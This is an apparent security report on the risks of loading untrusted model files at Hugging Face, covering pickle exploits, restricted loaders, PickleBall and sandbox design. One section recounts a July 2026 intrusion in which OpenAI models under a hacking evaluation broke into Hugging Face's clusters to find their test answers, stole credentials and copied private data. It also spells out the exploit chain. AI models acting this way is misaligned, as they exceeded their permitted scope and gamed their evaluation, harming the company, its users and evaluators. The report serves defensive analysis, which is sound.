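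Within two months, on May 31, 2024, Hugging Face disclosed a separate incident of unauthorized access to its Spaces platform. It said that someone might have read some of the secrets that owners had stored there. It revoked some access tokens found among those secrets and advised users to replace their tokens, preferably with fine-grained ones. In the disclosure, Hugging Face did not explain how the intruder got in or connect the incident to a malicious model file or to the findings of Wiz or HiddenLayer.

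### A dataset that returned the worker's secrets

In July 2026, OpenAI models exploited this kind of weakness in a real attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was evaluating the models' hacking ability, and they broke in to look for the answers to their test.

Hugging Face published a short notice on July 16 and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. The security company Anzenna points out that 4,914 of these actions took place before the models reached Hugging Face. The other 12,700 or so took place over the last three days.

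The models got in through the dataset server, which processes uploaded datasets so people can view and search them on the website. A dataset can include a configuration that specifies which files the server should load and how. The worker program that reads the configuration and loads the files ran in a pod in one of Hugging Face's production clusters.

The models first tried to make the worker fetch remote addresses, including the metadata service that Wiz had used. The loading library allowed only addresses on Hugging Face's own platform, so it rejected every attempt before fetching anything. But the restriction applied only to web addresses and did not cover paths on the worker's own disk.

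HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers, allowed the use of such a path. An HDF5 file can point to another file that holds its raw data, which is a legitimate feature for data that is too large or awkward to copy. The models uploaded a dataset of three HDF5 files, each pointing to a file on the worker's disk. One of those files held the worker's environment variables, and the other two held parts of its source code. The worker read these files as data and returned their contents through the public interface for previewing a dataset.

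According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models uploaded the dataset at 04:35 UTC on July 11 and obtained the worker's environment three minutes later. The environment contained keys for Amazon's cloud and a fixed password for an internal database, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which draws on Hugging Face's timeline. The source code was also useful because it showed the models how the worker turned a configuration into actions.

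The attacker had not yet run any code. The dataset contained no pickle, so neither a pickle scanner nor a restricted pickle loader would have stopped the attack. The flaw was that the dataset loader let an untrusted file point to any location on the disk. The attacker obtained Hugging Face's credentials only because the worker kept them where the same process could read them.

Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described both ways in as code-execution paths, one of them a "remote-code dataset loader". The timeline published eleven days later described a file read instead. An operator who relied on the first account might have concluded that preventing code execution would have been enough.

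OpenAI also reports a memory bug that Hugging Face's summary does not list. Another crafted HDF5 file caused a worker to read past the end of the data and return a small piece of adjacent memory. A static scanner can have the same kind of parser bug.

### From a template to running code

The models gained the ability to run commands through a different flaw in the same loader. The flaw involved Jinja2, a Python tool that fills in text templates by evaluating the expression in each placeholder. Web developers use it, for example, to put a visitor's name on a page.

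The loader supported a kind of file that describes where pieces of data are stored, and it passed some of its fields to Jinja2. One field should have contained a number giving a position in a file. The models instead put in an expression that reached Python's built-in functions, and the worker evaluated it. OpenAI notes that the expression ran "unsandboxed", meaning nothing limited what it could call.

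The result was much the same as loading a malicious pickle, although the description looked like plain data. Scanners look for pickle's function calls, which are well known, but here the danger came from how one program interpreted a field meant to hold a number.

The published accounts differ on when this began. OpenAI dates the first confirmed command on a worker to 16:07 UTC on July 11. In Delinea's version of Hugging Face's timeline, commands read a token inside the pod at 10:10 that morning. Neither account explains the gap of almost six hours. By OpenAI's count, the models eventually ran code on 41 of the dataset server's workers.

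### From the worker to a shared account

The most serious part of the intrusion took place on the evening of July 11. The times below come from OpenAI, Delinea and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze.

| Time on July 11 (UTC) | What the models did | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 04:38 | Received the worker's environment variables | OpenAI |
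| 16:07 | Ran their first confirmed command on a worker | OpenAI |
| 19:53 | Gained full control of a node | noze |
| 19:59 | Logged in to an internal database with the fixed password | Delinea |
| 20:23 to 21:32 | Read the cluster's secrets, including 136 keys stored together | Delinea |
| 21:23 | Used a stolen key to join the company's private network | noze |
| 22:43 | Gained administrator rights on other clusters | noze |

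The models got from the worker to the node through the same weakness Wiz had used. Code running in the pod requested the node's credentials from the metadata service and received them. The earlier list of permitted addresses did not block these requests, because it applied to the dataset loader and the models were now sending requests from their own code.

Hugging Face said in April 2024 that it had resolved all the issues Wiz had exploited. It may have done so in the clusters Wiz examined. But more than two years later a dataset worker could still reach the metadata service, so the company had not blocked that access everywhere it opened untrusted files.

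The node's credentials had limits. OpenAI describes one model that obtained them from a different worker. The model could read the details of that node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider lists and for the cluster's secrets.

The models that got further did so by using a more powerful identity. Acting as the node, they listed the pods and found those of a storage driver, a program that attaches disks to other pods. They requested new tokens for the driver's identity from Kubernetes and received tokens valid for 24 hours. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, which was more than it needed.

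Kubernetes can check each new pod against an admission policy before starting it. Hugging Face had no policy that rejected privileged pods, which have few of the usual restrictions. The models were therefore able to create a privileged pod with the node's whole disk attached, which gave them root access, or full control of the machine. They then spread to eleven nodes.

Next the models read the cluster's stored secrets. A single object held 136 keys, so they got all of them with one successful request. Hugging Face traced everything the models did afterwards to that request.

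One of the keys belonged to an internal broker, a service through which staff and programs connected to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had given the broker's connector a single credential for many clusters and placed the credential in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights, so anyone who held it was an administrator on all of those clusters. A request to the broker also returned a list of its destinations, about 54 according to OpenAI, with their addresses.

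According to Delinea, the models became administrators on two clusters within one second, then reached most of the others with the same setup. OpenAI describes this step more narrowly, as administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. In both versions, a flaw in processing one dataset led to access to clusters that had nothing to do with loading datasets. About six and a half hours passed between the first confirmed command and the shared account.

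Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, counts twelve steps in the intrusion, ten of which consisted of reading something. That count suits its business and depends on how the steps are divided. Creating the privileged pod, for instance, was a significant step that wasn't a read. Still, other accounts support the basic observation. Anzenna agrees that getting in took real exploitation, but says the models then mostly used identities and rights that were already there.

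### What the models reached and copied

According to Hugging Face's summary, the models accessed customer content in only five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test the models were trying to solve. They also read records of search queries sent to the dataset server. The company found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

OpenAI's later report contains more. It says that the models:

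- downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories
- copied a private 731-megabyte file of test material from a user's account
- took rows from private datasets and published some of them in a public one
- collected credentials for the company's private network, several cloud providers, its code hosting and its internal messaging system.

Some of the private data may come from the five datasets that Hugging Face counted, so the two descriptions could be compatible. The descriptions are harder to reconcile about forged tokens. The stolen secrets included a signing key that Hugging Face's systems used to mark identity tokens as genuine, which let the models produce valid tokens of their own. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the only observed use of the forged tokens was to read the attacker's own private datasets. OpenAI says the models used a forged token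 to download the 731-megabyte file from somebody else's account.

OpenAI is probably in a better position than Hugging Face to know what the models copied, because it could examine its own systems as well as the material the models had left elsewhere. Hugging Face had to reconstruct events from its platform's logs and the part of the attacker's log that it recovered. Both companies hired outside specialists, but the published accounts come from OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, and Hugging Face, which was attacked, and both have reputations to protect.

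The models also tried to change Hugging Face's own software. On July 13 they modified a private code repository, opened a draft pull request and started the repository's automated checks, which sent a signal to an outside address. The pull request was then closed and the branch deleted, and none of the changes reached a release. According to the noze summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits, branches or changes to its automated checks. This differs from OpenAI's account, and the deletion of the branch might explain why.

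For people who download models, the most reassuring result is that the company's published container images and packages matched their expected fingerprints. The company also found no evidence of tampering with public models. An attacker with the same access and time who wanted to alter them might have succeeded.

### Which defences held

Hugging Face's permissions in Amazon's cloud stopped the models from using the node's credentials to take control of the cloud account. Anzenna reports that the cloud refused every call that would have changed something. Delinea adds that all the destructive calls used a dry-run option, which checks whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out, so the models were not trying to destroy anything with those calls. The refusals are still good evidence that the permissions worked, because a dry run tests the same permissions as a real request.

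The hub's main database accepted connections only from approved origins, and the models' two attempts to connect to it timed out. The dataset server's internal database, by contrast, accepted a password stored in the worker's environment, and the models logged in six minutes after taking over a node. Hugging Face found no changes to that database in its audit log and no bulk copying in its network records, but the models had access to the contents for as long as the password worked.

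Anzenna draws a general rule from such contrasts that the successful controls made an action impossible, while the failed ones depended on someone or something noticing a problem. This fits the databases well. It fits the shared administrator account less well, because the problem there was that Hugging Face had given the account too many rights, which didn't depend on anyone noticing anything.

Detection also failed at the last step. Hugging Face's AI-based tools combined signals from several monitoring systems into what the company called "a coherent attack signal". But the system did not raise the alert's severity, so it never called the engineer on duty. This did more harm because the intrusion ran over a weekend. According to noze, the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut the models' network access.

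### What Hugging Face fixed

By July 16, Hugging Face had closed the loader's vulnerable paths, removed the attacker from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the models had accessed, and it had begun replacing others as a precaution. It also told users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts.

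Other changes addressed what happened after the models got in. The company introduced stricter admission controls for new pods and changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. It also blocked pods from using the metadata service, this time for all workloads, as Delinea reports from the timeline. For services that open files, this is the most significant of the changes because it removes the route from a compromised pod to its node that both Wiz and the OpenAI models had used.

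Closing the loader's two paths was necessary, but it gives less lasting protection. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, notes that both paths went through the same loader, controlled by user-supplied configuration. A loader that supports many formats and options may well have other flaws, as the memory bug in OpenAI's report suggests. It is unclear from the July 16 notice and the published summary of the timeline whether Hugging Face removed the long-lived secrets from its dataset workers. If they are still there, another file-reading flaw could expose them again.

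### The cases compared

The table lists the Spaces build step separately because Wiz reached a different system through it. It leaves out the May 2024 exposure of Spaces secrets because Hugging Face did not disclose how it began.

| Service | File opened | Secrets in reach | Network in reach | Extent of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion service, February 2024 | Model containing a pickle | SFconvertbot's token; possibly tokens that users entered | The internet | No known misuse; the researchers stopped early |
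| Inference API, April 2024 | Private model containing a pickle | Node credentials, then secrets in the cluster | The internet, the metadata service and the cluster's control interface | The researchers read secrets that could have led to other customers' models; no known misuse |
| Spaces build step, April 2024 | Dockerfile | None reported | A registry shared with other customers | The researchers could have overwritten other customers' images; no known misuse |
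| Dataset worker, July 2026 | Dataset configuration with HDF5 files, then a template | Cloud keys and a database password, then node credentials and 136 stored keys | The metadata service, the cluster's control interface, an internal database and, later, the company's private network | Administrator rights on several clusters; private data and code copied; no known changes to public models |

The damage column is a poor guide to which service was weakest, because HiddenLayer and Wiz stopped on purpose, while the OpenAI models continued for as long as they could. Anyone who had stolen SFconvertbot's token in 2024 could have proposed changes to any public repository. That might have harmed the hub's users more than the models did in 2026, since the models were mainly looking for test answers.

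The file column shows that little of the problem is specific to pickle. Banning the format would have stopped the attacks on the conversion service and the Inference API, but it would not have protected the build step, where the dangerous input was a list of build instructions, or the dataset worker, where it was a dataset's description of its own files.

In the published accounts of all four cases, nobody had to exploit a flaw in container isolation software. Wiz and the OpenAI models got beyond their containers through a metadata service that answered requests from pods, a registry with loose permissions, and roles with more rights than they needed. A stronger container barrier would have made little difference if the same credentials and connections had remained available inside it.

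All of these cases come from one company, so they cannot show how common the weakness is at other hubs. Wiz did not think the weakness was unique to Hugging Face, and expected many companies that run customers' models on shared machines to have trouble isolating those customers from one another.

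## Can a service read a pickle without letting it run code?

A service can usually do this with a restricted loader, a program that follows a pickle's instructions but refuses any function that is not on an approved list. This would stop the malicious pickles that HiddenLayer and Wiz used. However, a restricted loader also refuses some legitimate models, and researchers have found flaws in PyTorch's version that could let a hostile file run code anyway.

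### How the loader handles a function call

PyTorch's `torch.load` has a mode called `weights_only` that reads the pickle with a stricter program than Python's own. In one version of its source code, PyTorch handles a function call as follows:

1. The loader reads the next instruction. If it is not one of the 34 kinds the loader supports, loading stops with an error.
2. If the instruction is GLOBAL, the loader reads the names of the module and the function. It always rejects four modules that give access to Python's internals or the operating system, even if a user has approved something in them.
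3. It looks for the full name in a fixed table of functions and types that PyTorch has already loaded. If the name is there, the loader puts the matching function on the stack.
4. If not, it checks a second list of names the user has approved. If the name isn't there either, loading stops.
5. When a REDUCE instruction asks for a call, the loader checks the function on the stack against both lists again before calling it.

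A file can't make the loader import a module, so it can't run code that way either. By default, the loader also lets the instruction that restores an object's contents work only on tensors, model parameters and one kind of dictionary.

Most of the approved names are number and storage types. The main functions are ten that rebuild different kinds of tensor and one that handles customised tensors. The list has since grown slightly, and the version that Qin and colleagues extracted for their scanner in 2026 also includes Python's types for sets, complex numbers and editable byte strings.

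The loader refuses any function that isn't on its list, whether or not the function is dangerous. The version described above would refuse even the harmless byte-string pickle from earlier, because `encode` isn't listed. But nobody has to recognise a dangerous function in advance, as they do with a scanner's deny list. Because the same program checks and runs each instruction, a damaged pickle also can't end the check early and leave unchecked instructions to run.

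### The change in the conversion script

Hugging Face's conversion service could have used this mode almost from the start. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates the mode's first release, in PyTorch 1.13, to November 2022, the month of the service's first recorded conversion. The mode was off by default then, according to PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, and remained so until version 2.6.

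The change to `convert.py` consisted of one added setting. The first line below is from Hugging Face's older script and the second from its newer one:

```
loaded = torch.load(pt_filename, map_location="cpu")
loaded = torch.load(pt_filename, map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
```

With the second line, loading a pickle that refers to an unapproved function fails with an error before the pickle's code can tamper with the later checks. The script turns on the restricted loader explicitly, so the protection applies even on versions of PyTorch where it is off by default. PyTorch's manual also describes an environment variable that turns the restricted loader off, but only for programs that don't specify the setting.

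### Legitimate models that don't load

A fixed list works for a file that contains only tensors in ordinary containers. Some libraries instead save a whole model object that uses their own classes and sometimes includes details of the training run. PyTorch's default list doesn't include those classes.

Kellas and colleagues estimated how common this is on Hugging Face. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered a model only as a pickle and had at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of the 1,426 they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that used a name outside the default list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Their files used only 36 different names outside the list, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and `transformers`.

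This sample is well suited to studying conversion, because repositories without a safetensors file are the ones that need the service. The estimate may be inaccurate for less popular models, which the team didn't sample.

Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so in its own loading function because its models need classes that PyTorch doesn't approve. One Flair model for finding names in English text has had more than a million downloads. Users who follow its documented instructions get the unrestricted loader, whatever PyTorch's default is.

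### A separate list for each library

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. A harmless model should need only the functions that rebuild its own objects. The library's source code shows which objects those are, so PickleBall can work out the list without opening the untrusted file.

It actually makes two lists for each type of model. One contains the functions and classes that a file may import, and the other contains the functions it may call. The paper has a small made-up library with a class named `Model`, which stores its weights in a class named `Tensor`. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function for reading weights from a named file. PickleBall's rules would work on it like this:

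1. PickleBall starts with `Model`. This class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall permits files to import it and puts the type of its contents, `Tensor`, in a queue.
2. It takes `Tensor` from the queue and finds the `__reduce__` method. It adds the function that the method returns to both lists, and looks at the types of the function's arguments.
3. The only argument is a file name, which is plain text and leads to no further classes. The queue is empty, so the lists are complete.

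PickleBall also examines any subclasses it finds, and looks at each class only once. Its lists for the popular `sentence_transformers` library permit 1,087 imports but only 61 calls. The harmless models from that library used five imports and two calls. The import list is therefore much wider than necessary, but the call list matters more for security.

When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the lists. It substitutes an empty placeholder for each unapproved import, which raises an error only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore load even if the analysis missed a class that turns out not to matter, such as a record of the training settings.

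### The test of PickleBall

The team tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to get past scanners. A harmless model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output as it did with ordinary pickle.

| Tool | Harmless models accepted (of 252) | Malicious models stopped or flagged (of 84) |
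|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` mode | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 |
| ModelTracer | 252 (100%) | 44 |

Both loaders stopped every malicious file, while both scanners missed some. The scanners accepted more of the harmless models.

PyTorch's mode averaged 62.3% because it loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none of the 95 from the other four: Flair, PyAnnote (for audio) and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95. It did worse than PyTorch's mode in one library, where two speech models loaded correctly but then opened another pickle while running.

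The average also depends on which libraries the team chose. It looked for ones that define their own model classes, which made the test harder for PyTorch's fixed list than the hub as a whole would be. The mode failed on 37.7% of the harmless models here, compared with 15.4% of the repositories in the team's wider sample and 1.8% of the 3,000 popular harmless models that Pradhan's team tested. An operator would have to measure the rate on the files its own users submit.

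Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models with a naming problem. A model might refer to a class as `models.common.Conv` when PickleBall's list had the same class as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. The YOLO developers or an operator could probably fix this by treating the two names as equivalent, but someone would have to check that the short name couldn't refer to a different class.

PickleBall took 9 to 30 seconds to make the lists for a library and added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading a model. It also required some manual work because the analysis couldn't handle all of Python's features. The researchers edited the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, and used PyTorch's own list to supplement the analysis of PyTorch.

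The perfect score against malicious files is good evidence that restricted loading stops today's attacks, which mostly call functions no model needs. It is weaker evidence that restricted loading would stop an attacker who knows the lists and builds an attack from approved functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack, but they leave open whether one is possible against PickleBall or PyTorch's mode. In their made-up library, the permitted function opens whatever file the pickle names, so a hostile model could use it to open another file on the machine. A similar file read exposed the dataset worker's secrets in July 2026.

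### What a converter can do with a refused file

When PyTorch rejects a file, the simplest response is to leave the model unconverted. Hugging Face's newer script then stops the whole conversion if the model was made for `transformers`. For other libraries, it records the error and goes on to the next file. This is safe for the service, but people who want the model still have only the pickle, and may open it without restrictions.

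The service could ask the model's owner to save the file again as a plain state dict, which PyTorch recommends. The owner would load the old pickle on their own machine and would usually have good reason to trust it. But many owners wouldn't respond, judging by the share of the conversion bot's pull requests that owners have left open.

An operator can also approve more names. PyTorch has a function that lists the unapproved names in a file without loading it, though it can miss types that the pickle creates during loading. Only 36 names were refused across 219 popular repositories, so reviewing the common ones by hand is practical. PyTorch's error message includes instructions for approving a refused name if the user trusts it, but the operator has to make that decision, because a service that approved names automatically would let an attacker approve functions in almost any module.

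PickleBall would make much of this review unnecessary, and its placeholders suit a converter, which needs the tensors and can discard the training records. But the service would have to identify the library and class each model came from and keep the right version of that library. It would also need code to extract the tensors from the loaded object. Hugging Face's script needs a dictionary of tensors, so an object from Flair or YOLO might load correctly and still fail to convert.

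For the remaining files, a service can load the pickle without restrictions in a separate sandbox that it destroys afterwards. The attacker's code may then run, so the service's safety depends entirely on what the sandbox can reach.

### Flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader

The most serious known flaw is CVE-2025-32434. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that a model could run commands even with `weights_only` turned on. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0. The affected versions include every release in which the mode was available but off by default.

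The published explanations of the flaw differ. Zhou and Song, the engineers who found it, attribute it in their talk *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025) to TorchScript files, which can contain code and which `torch.load` accepted even in restricted mode. On Red Hat's bug tracker, a software packager named Alexander Lent blames an old tar-based file format that PyTorch could only load unsafely but continued to load. In both accounts, the flaw was in a route through `torch.load` where the list of approved functions gave no protection, not in the list itself.

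Hugging Face had probably turned on the restricted mode in its conversion service by early June 2024, before PyTorch 2.6.0 was released. Every version of PyTorch it could have used then had the flaw, so a suitable file might still have run code in the same environment as the bot's token. There is no public evidence that anyone tried this.

A different kind of flaw followed in January 2026. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory in restricted mode and possibly run code. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists all PyTorch versions before 2.10.0 as affected. A US government assessment on GCVE's page of the same title (2026) recorded no exploitation as of January 30.

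One cause was that PyTorch did not check the size a file declared for a tensor against the data in the file. The security company Cato Networks reported a fault with the same description in December 2025. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, writes that the report was closed as out of scope on January 29, two days after the GitHub advisory appeared. Cato's fault may have been the same one, already fixed, but Cherny gives no affected versions and doesn't mention 2.10.0. Despite its title, the article doesn't describe a working takeover through PyTorch, though it explains how a file could reach memory outside a tensor.

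Comparitech's newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes another possible case, from a talk at the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference. The talk was about TorchScript files that reached a memory flaw despite the restricted mode, and the speakers demonstrated the attack on a live installation of OpenSearch, a search program. The newsletter gives no PyTorch versions, so PyTorch may have since fixed the flaw.

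An operator gets these fixes only by updating PyTorch, and old versions stay in use for years. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, each packaged in a Debian release, as still vulnerable to the memory flaw. The setting in Hugging Face's script looks the same whether the installed PyTorch version is fixed or vulnerable.

### Does a restricted loader make isolation unnecessary?

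Bandit checks Python code for security problems, and its manual page *B614* describes `weights_only` as a safe alternative to ordinary loading. A developer who follows the manual can clear Bandit's warning with a one-word change. According to Zhou and Song, PyTorch's own documentation also described the mode as safe before the 2025 flaw.

The restricted mode may well be enough for a researcher who loads well-known models on a laptop and keeps PyTorch up to date. The approved list is short, both restricted loaders stopped every malicious file in the PickleBall test, and the government assessment of the 2026 flaw recorded no attacks. A sandbox also costs money and takes effort to run.

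PyTorch's restricted mode isn't enough for a service that opens any file a stranger submits. An attacker can choose the file format, the tensor sizes and the series of instructions. Every version of PyTorch before 2.10.0 has at least one published flaw that could let such a file get past the restricted mode. The mode was already more than two years old when the first of these flaws became public.

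PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox and describes safetensors as the safest format for weights. In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added a list of the mode's limits to the manual. The mode doesn't protect against files designed to exhaust the machine's resources, and memory corruption may still be possible. A file can also load normally but produce an unexpected tensor that corrupts memory when the program uses it later. A converter could trigger this while copying or comparing tensors.

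Restricted loading therefore makes a conversion service harder to attack. In early 2024, an attacker needed only a pickle that named a suitable Python function. With restricted loading turned on and PyTorch up to date, the attacker needs an unfixed flaw in PyTorch, which rules out most people who upload malicious models. But the loader still has to unpack an archive, follow the attacker's instructions and build tensors with large amounts of compiled code, and a bug in any of these steps might be enough.

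If such an attack worked, the restrictions wouldn't limit the code once it was running. In a service like Hugging Face's, which converts many models in one process, the code could read the bot's token. It could also replace one of the approved functions, and the loader would then call the replacement for every later model. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that restricted loaders check for altered functions before they start, but code already running in the same process could tamper with that check too.

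## Where should the sandbox sit, and what should it be able to reach?

The sandbox should hold only the step that opens the untrusted file. Code inside it should be able to reach only that file and a place to write the result. Hugging Face's conversion service ran in a sandbox in 2024, and HiddenLayer did not report breaking out of it. An attacker could still have hijacked the service, because the bot's token, the internet connection and the next user's conversion were all inside the sandbox. A stronger container with the same contents would not have prevented this.

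### One program with two sets of rights

The conversion service took instructions from strangers and carried them out with the rights of an official account. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy if someone can trick it into misusing its rights. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper about an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

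Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write a debugging report to any file they named. The compiler also had permission to write in one of Tymshare's own directories, where it stored usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer, who didn't have permission to change the billing file, named it as the place for the debugging report. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the records.

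Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the company's directory, but some people had good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Scanners with deny lists have the same problem. Tymshare then let the compiler state whether it was using its own permission or the customer's, but some programs soon needed more than these two options.

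Hardy's solution is a capability, an item that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the company gives it another for the statistics file. The compiler no longer opens files by name, so a customer can't make it write to the billing file by naming that file.

The dataset worker that OpenAI's models exploited in July 2026 was a confused deputy of almost exactly this kind. An uploaded file contained a path on the worker's disk, and the worker opened that path with its own permissions. If the worker could have opened only the files another program passed to it, the path would have been useless.

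Capabilities alone would not have protected the conversion service. Tymshare's compiler ran its own code throughout the accident, but HiddenLayer's code ran inside the conversion program, where it could use everything the process held, including any capabilities. The token therefore has to be in a different process.

### Splitting a program in two

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how to make such a split, which they call privilege separation, and apply it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH's server needed full control of the machine for a few tasks, such as checking passwords. The same process also handled data from strangers on the internet, so a bug almost anywhere in it could give one of them full control.

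The team divided the server into a privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child process that handles all the network traffic. Before login, the child can see only an empty directory on the disk. For anything that needs more rights, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests at each stage, some of them only once, and shuts down if it receives any other.

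The most useful detail for a conversion service is how the monitor handles the server's secret signing key. The child needs a signature to prove the server's identity, so the monitor receives the data, signs it and returns the signature without handing over the key. An attacker who took over the child might obtain a signature on data of their choice, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

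After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues reviewed several earlier OpenSSH bugs that had let attackers take full control, and concluded that the split would have contained them all. One was in an external compression library, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. The team changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Login time rose from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds.

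Even with privilege separation, an attacker who controls the child process can send malformed requests to the monitor, use up the machine's resources or open network connections. An operator has to deal with these threats separately.

### A working example for documents

Dangerzone, a free program from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, applies similar ideas to file conversion. Journalists use it to open documents from strangers. Its developers assume that a determined attacker will find a flaw in the software that opens the document and take it over, according to Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024), in *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone*. The program works as follows:

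1. It sends the document into a sandbox as a stream of bytes.
2. Ordinary office software in the sandbox opens the document and draws each page.
3. The sandbox sends out only pixels, which Dangerzone's own description calls a huge list of colour values for each page.
4. Software outside the sandbox builds a new PDF from the pixels.

Dangerzone used to build the final PDF in a second container, but now builds it directly on the user's computer, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.8.0 is out* (2024) explains. This is reasonable only because the software outside the container never interprets the original document. A Dangerzone design note from before that change already treated everything the first container computes or sends out as untrusted.

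The sandbox has no network access, no folders shared with the user's computer and a read-only file system. Since version 0.7.0 it also uses gVisor, a program from Google that sits between a container and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary container sends its system calls straight to the kernel, so a kernel bug can let an attacker out. gVisor intercepts every call and handles most of them itself, and it is written in a language that prevents many memory bugs. To escape, an attacker would have to take over gVisor and then get past the strict limits on the system calls gVisor can make.

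Dangerzone has an easier job than a model converter. It can discard everything except the document's appearance, then use text recognition to make the new PDF searchable, whereas a model converter has to preserve every number exactly. A journalist reading the new PDF may also notice that a page looks wrong, but no one can read through a billion weights.

### A conversion service in four parts

A model conversion service could combine the two designs. One part would download the file, one would load it, one would check the result and one would propose it to the repository's owner:

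| Part | Receives | Secrets it holds | What it can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | The repository's name, from the user's request | A read token, for private models only | The hub |
| Converter | One open file | None | Nothing |
| Checker | The converter's output | None | Nothing |
| Publisher | The checked file, and the repository's name from the original request | A token for opening the pull request | The hub |

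Several parts of this design are documented practice. OpenSSH keeps its key in a separate process, and Dangerzone loads untrusted files without network access and rebuilds them outside the sandbox. Hugging Face has documented many of the checks on a safetensors file in its own library. The combined design is this report's inference from those precedents, as are the conclusions below about what each part would have stopped in 2024. Neither Hugging Face nor any of the researchers who studied its service has published a converter built this way.

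### Getting the file in

If a separate fetcher downloads the model file, the program that loads the pickle doesn't need a network connection. The fetcher copies bytes without interpreting them, so it exposes little for a malicious file to exploit.

*The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides on Hardy's problem, shows a similar arrangement, in which a small launcher opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. Programs refer to open files by number, but they can't gain access to other files by guessing numbers. A fetcher on the same machine could likewise hand the converter an open model file without giving it a path, a web address or the right to open anything else.

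Keeping users' tokens for private models outside the process that loads pickles would have prevented their theft. Hostile code left behind by an earlier job would have had no tokens to copy.

The fetcher could still become a confused deputy, since it downloads what a stranger requests. It should accept only the names of repositories on the hub. Otherwise, someone might use it to reach an internal address, as OpenAI's models tried to do through the dataset worker. It should also record the exact version of the file, so that the owner cannot replace the file between the download and the pull request.

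### Loading the file

The converter loads the pickle, preferably with the restricted loader, and writes out a safetensors file. The operator should assume that hostile code will sometimes run in the sandbox. That code could not impersonate SFconvertbot if the environment contained no token, and it could not contact an outside server if the sandbox had no network access. Destroying the sandbox after each job would also prevent the code from altering the next user's model. These three consequences are the most serious that HiddenLayer described.

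When a model comes in several files, each file should be a separate job in its own sandbox, so that a hostile file cannot change the conversion of the others. This would fit the existing procedure, because Hugging Face's script already converted such files one at a time.

Even with the network blocked, hostile code can leak data through the sandbox's output. Wiz made a model return the results of its commands as if they were ordinary output, which needed no outgoing connection. Hostile code in a converter could similarly copy any data it could read to the safetensors file, which the service would then publish in a pull request. The sandbox's own files should therefore contain no confidential information, including private source code.

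The converter also has to be cut off from the metadata service, from which both Wiz and the OpenAI models obtained the host machine's credentials. Wiz's recommended setting stops the service's replies from reaching a container. An operator can also give the host machine almost no rights in the cloud account, so that its credentials are of little use.

The remaining danger is an escape through a flaw in the container software. Wiz describes its 2024 attack on Hugging Face as a container escape, but the steps it published relied on the metadata service rather than on such a flaw. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, two researchers at Wiz, escaped containers at two other companies through a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics cards. At Replicate, which runs customers' models, access to the machine outside the container led them to a password for a shared database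 that held a queue of other customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, with access to customers' models and secrets.

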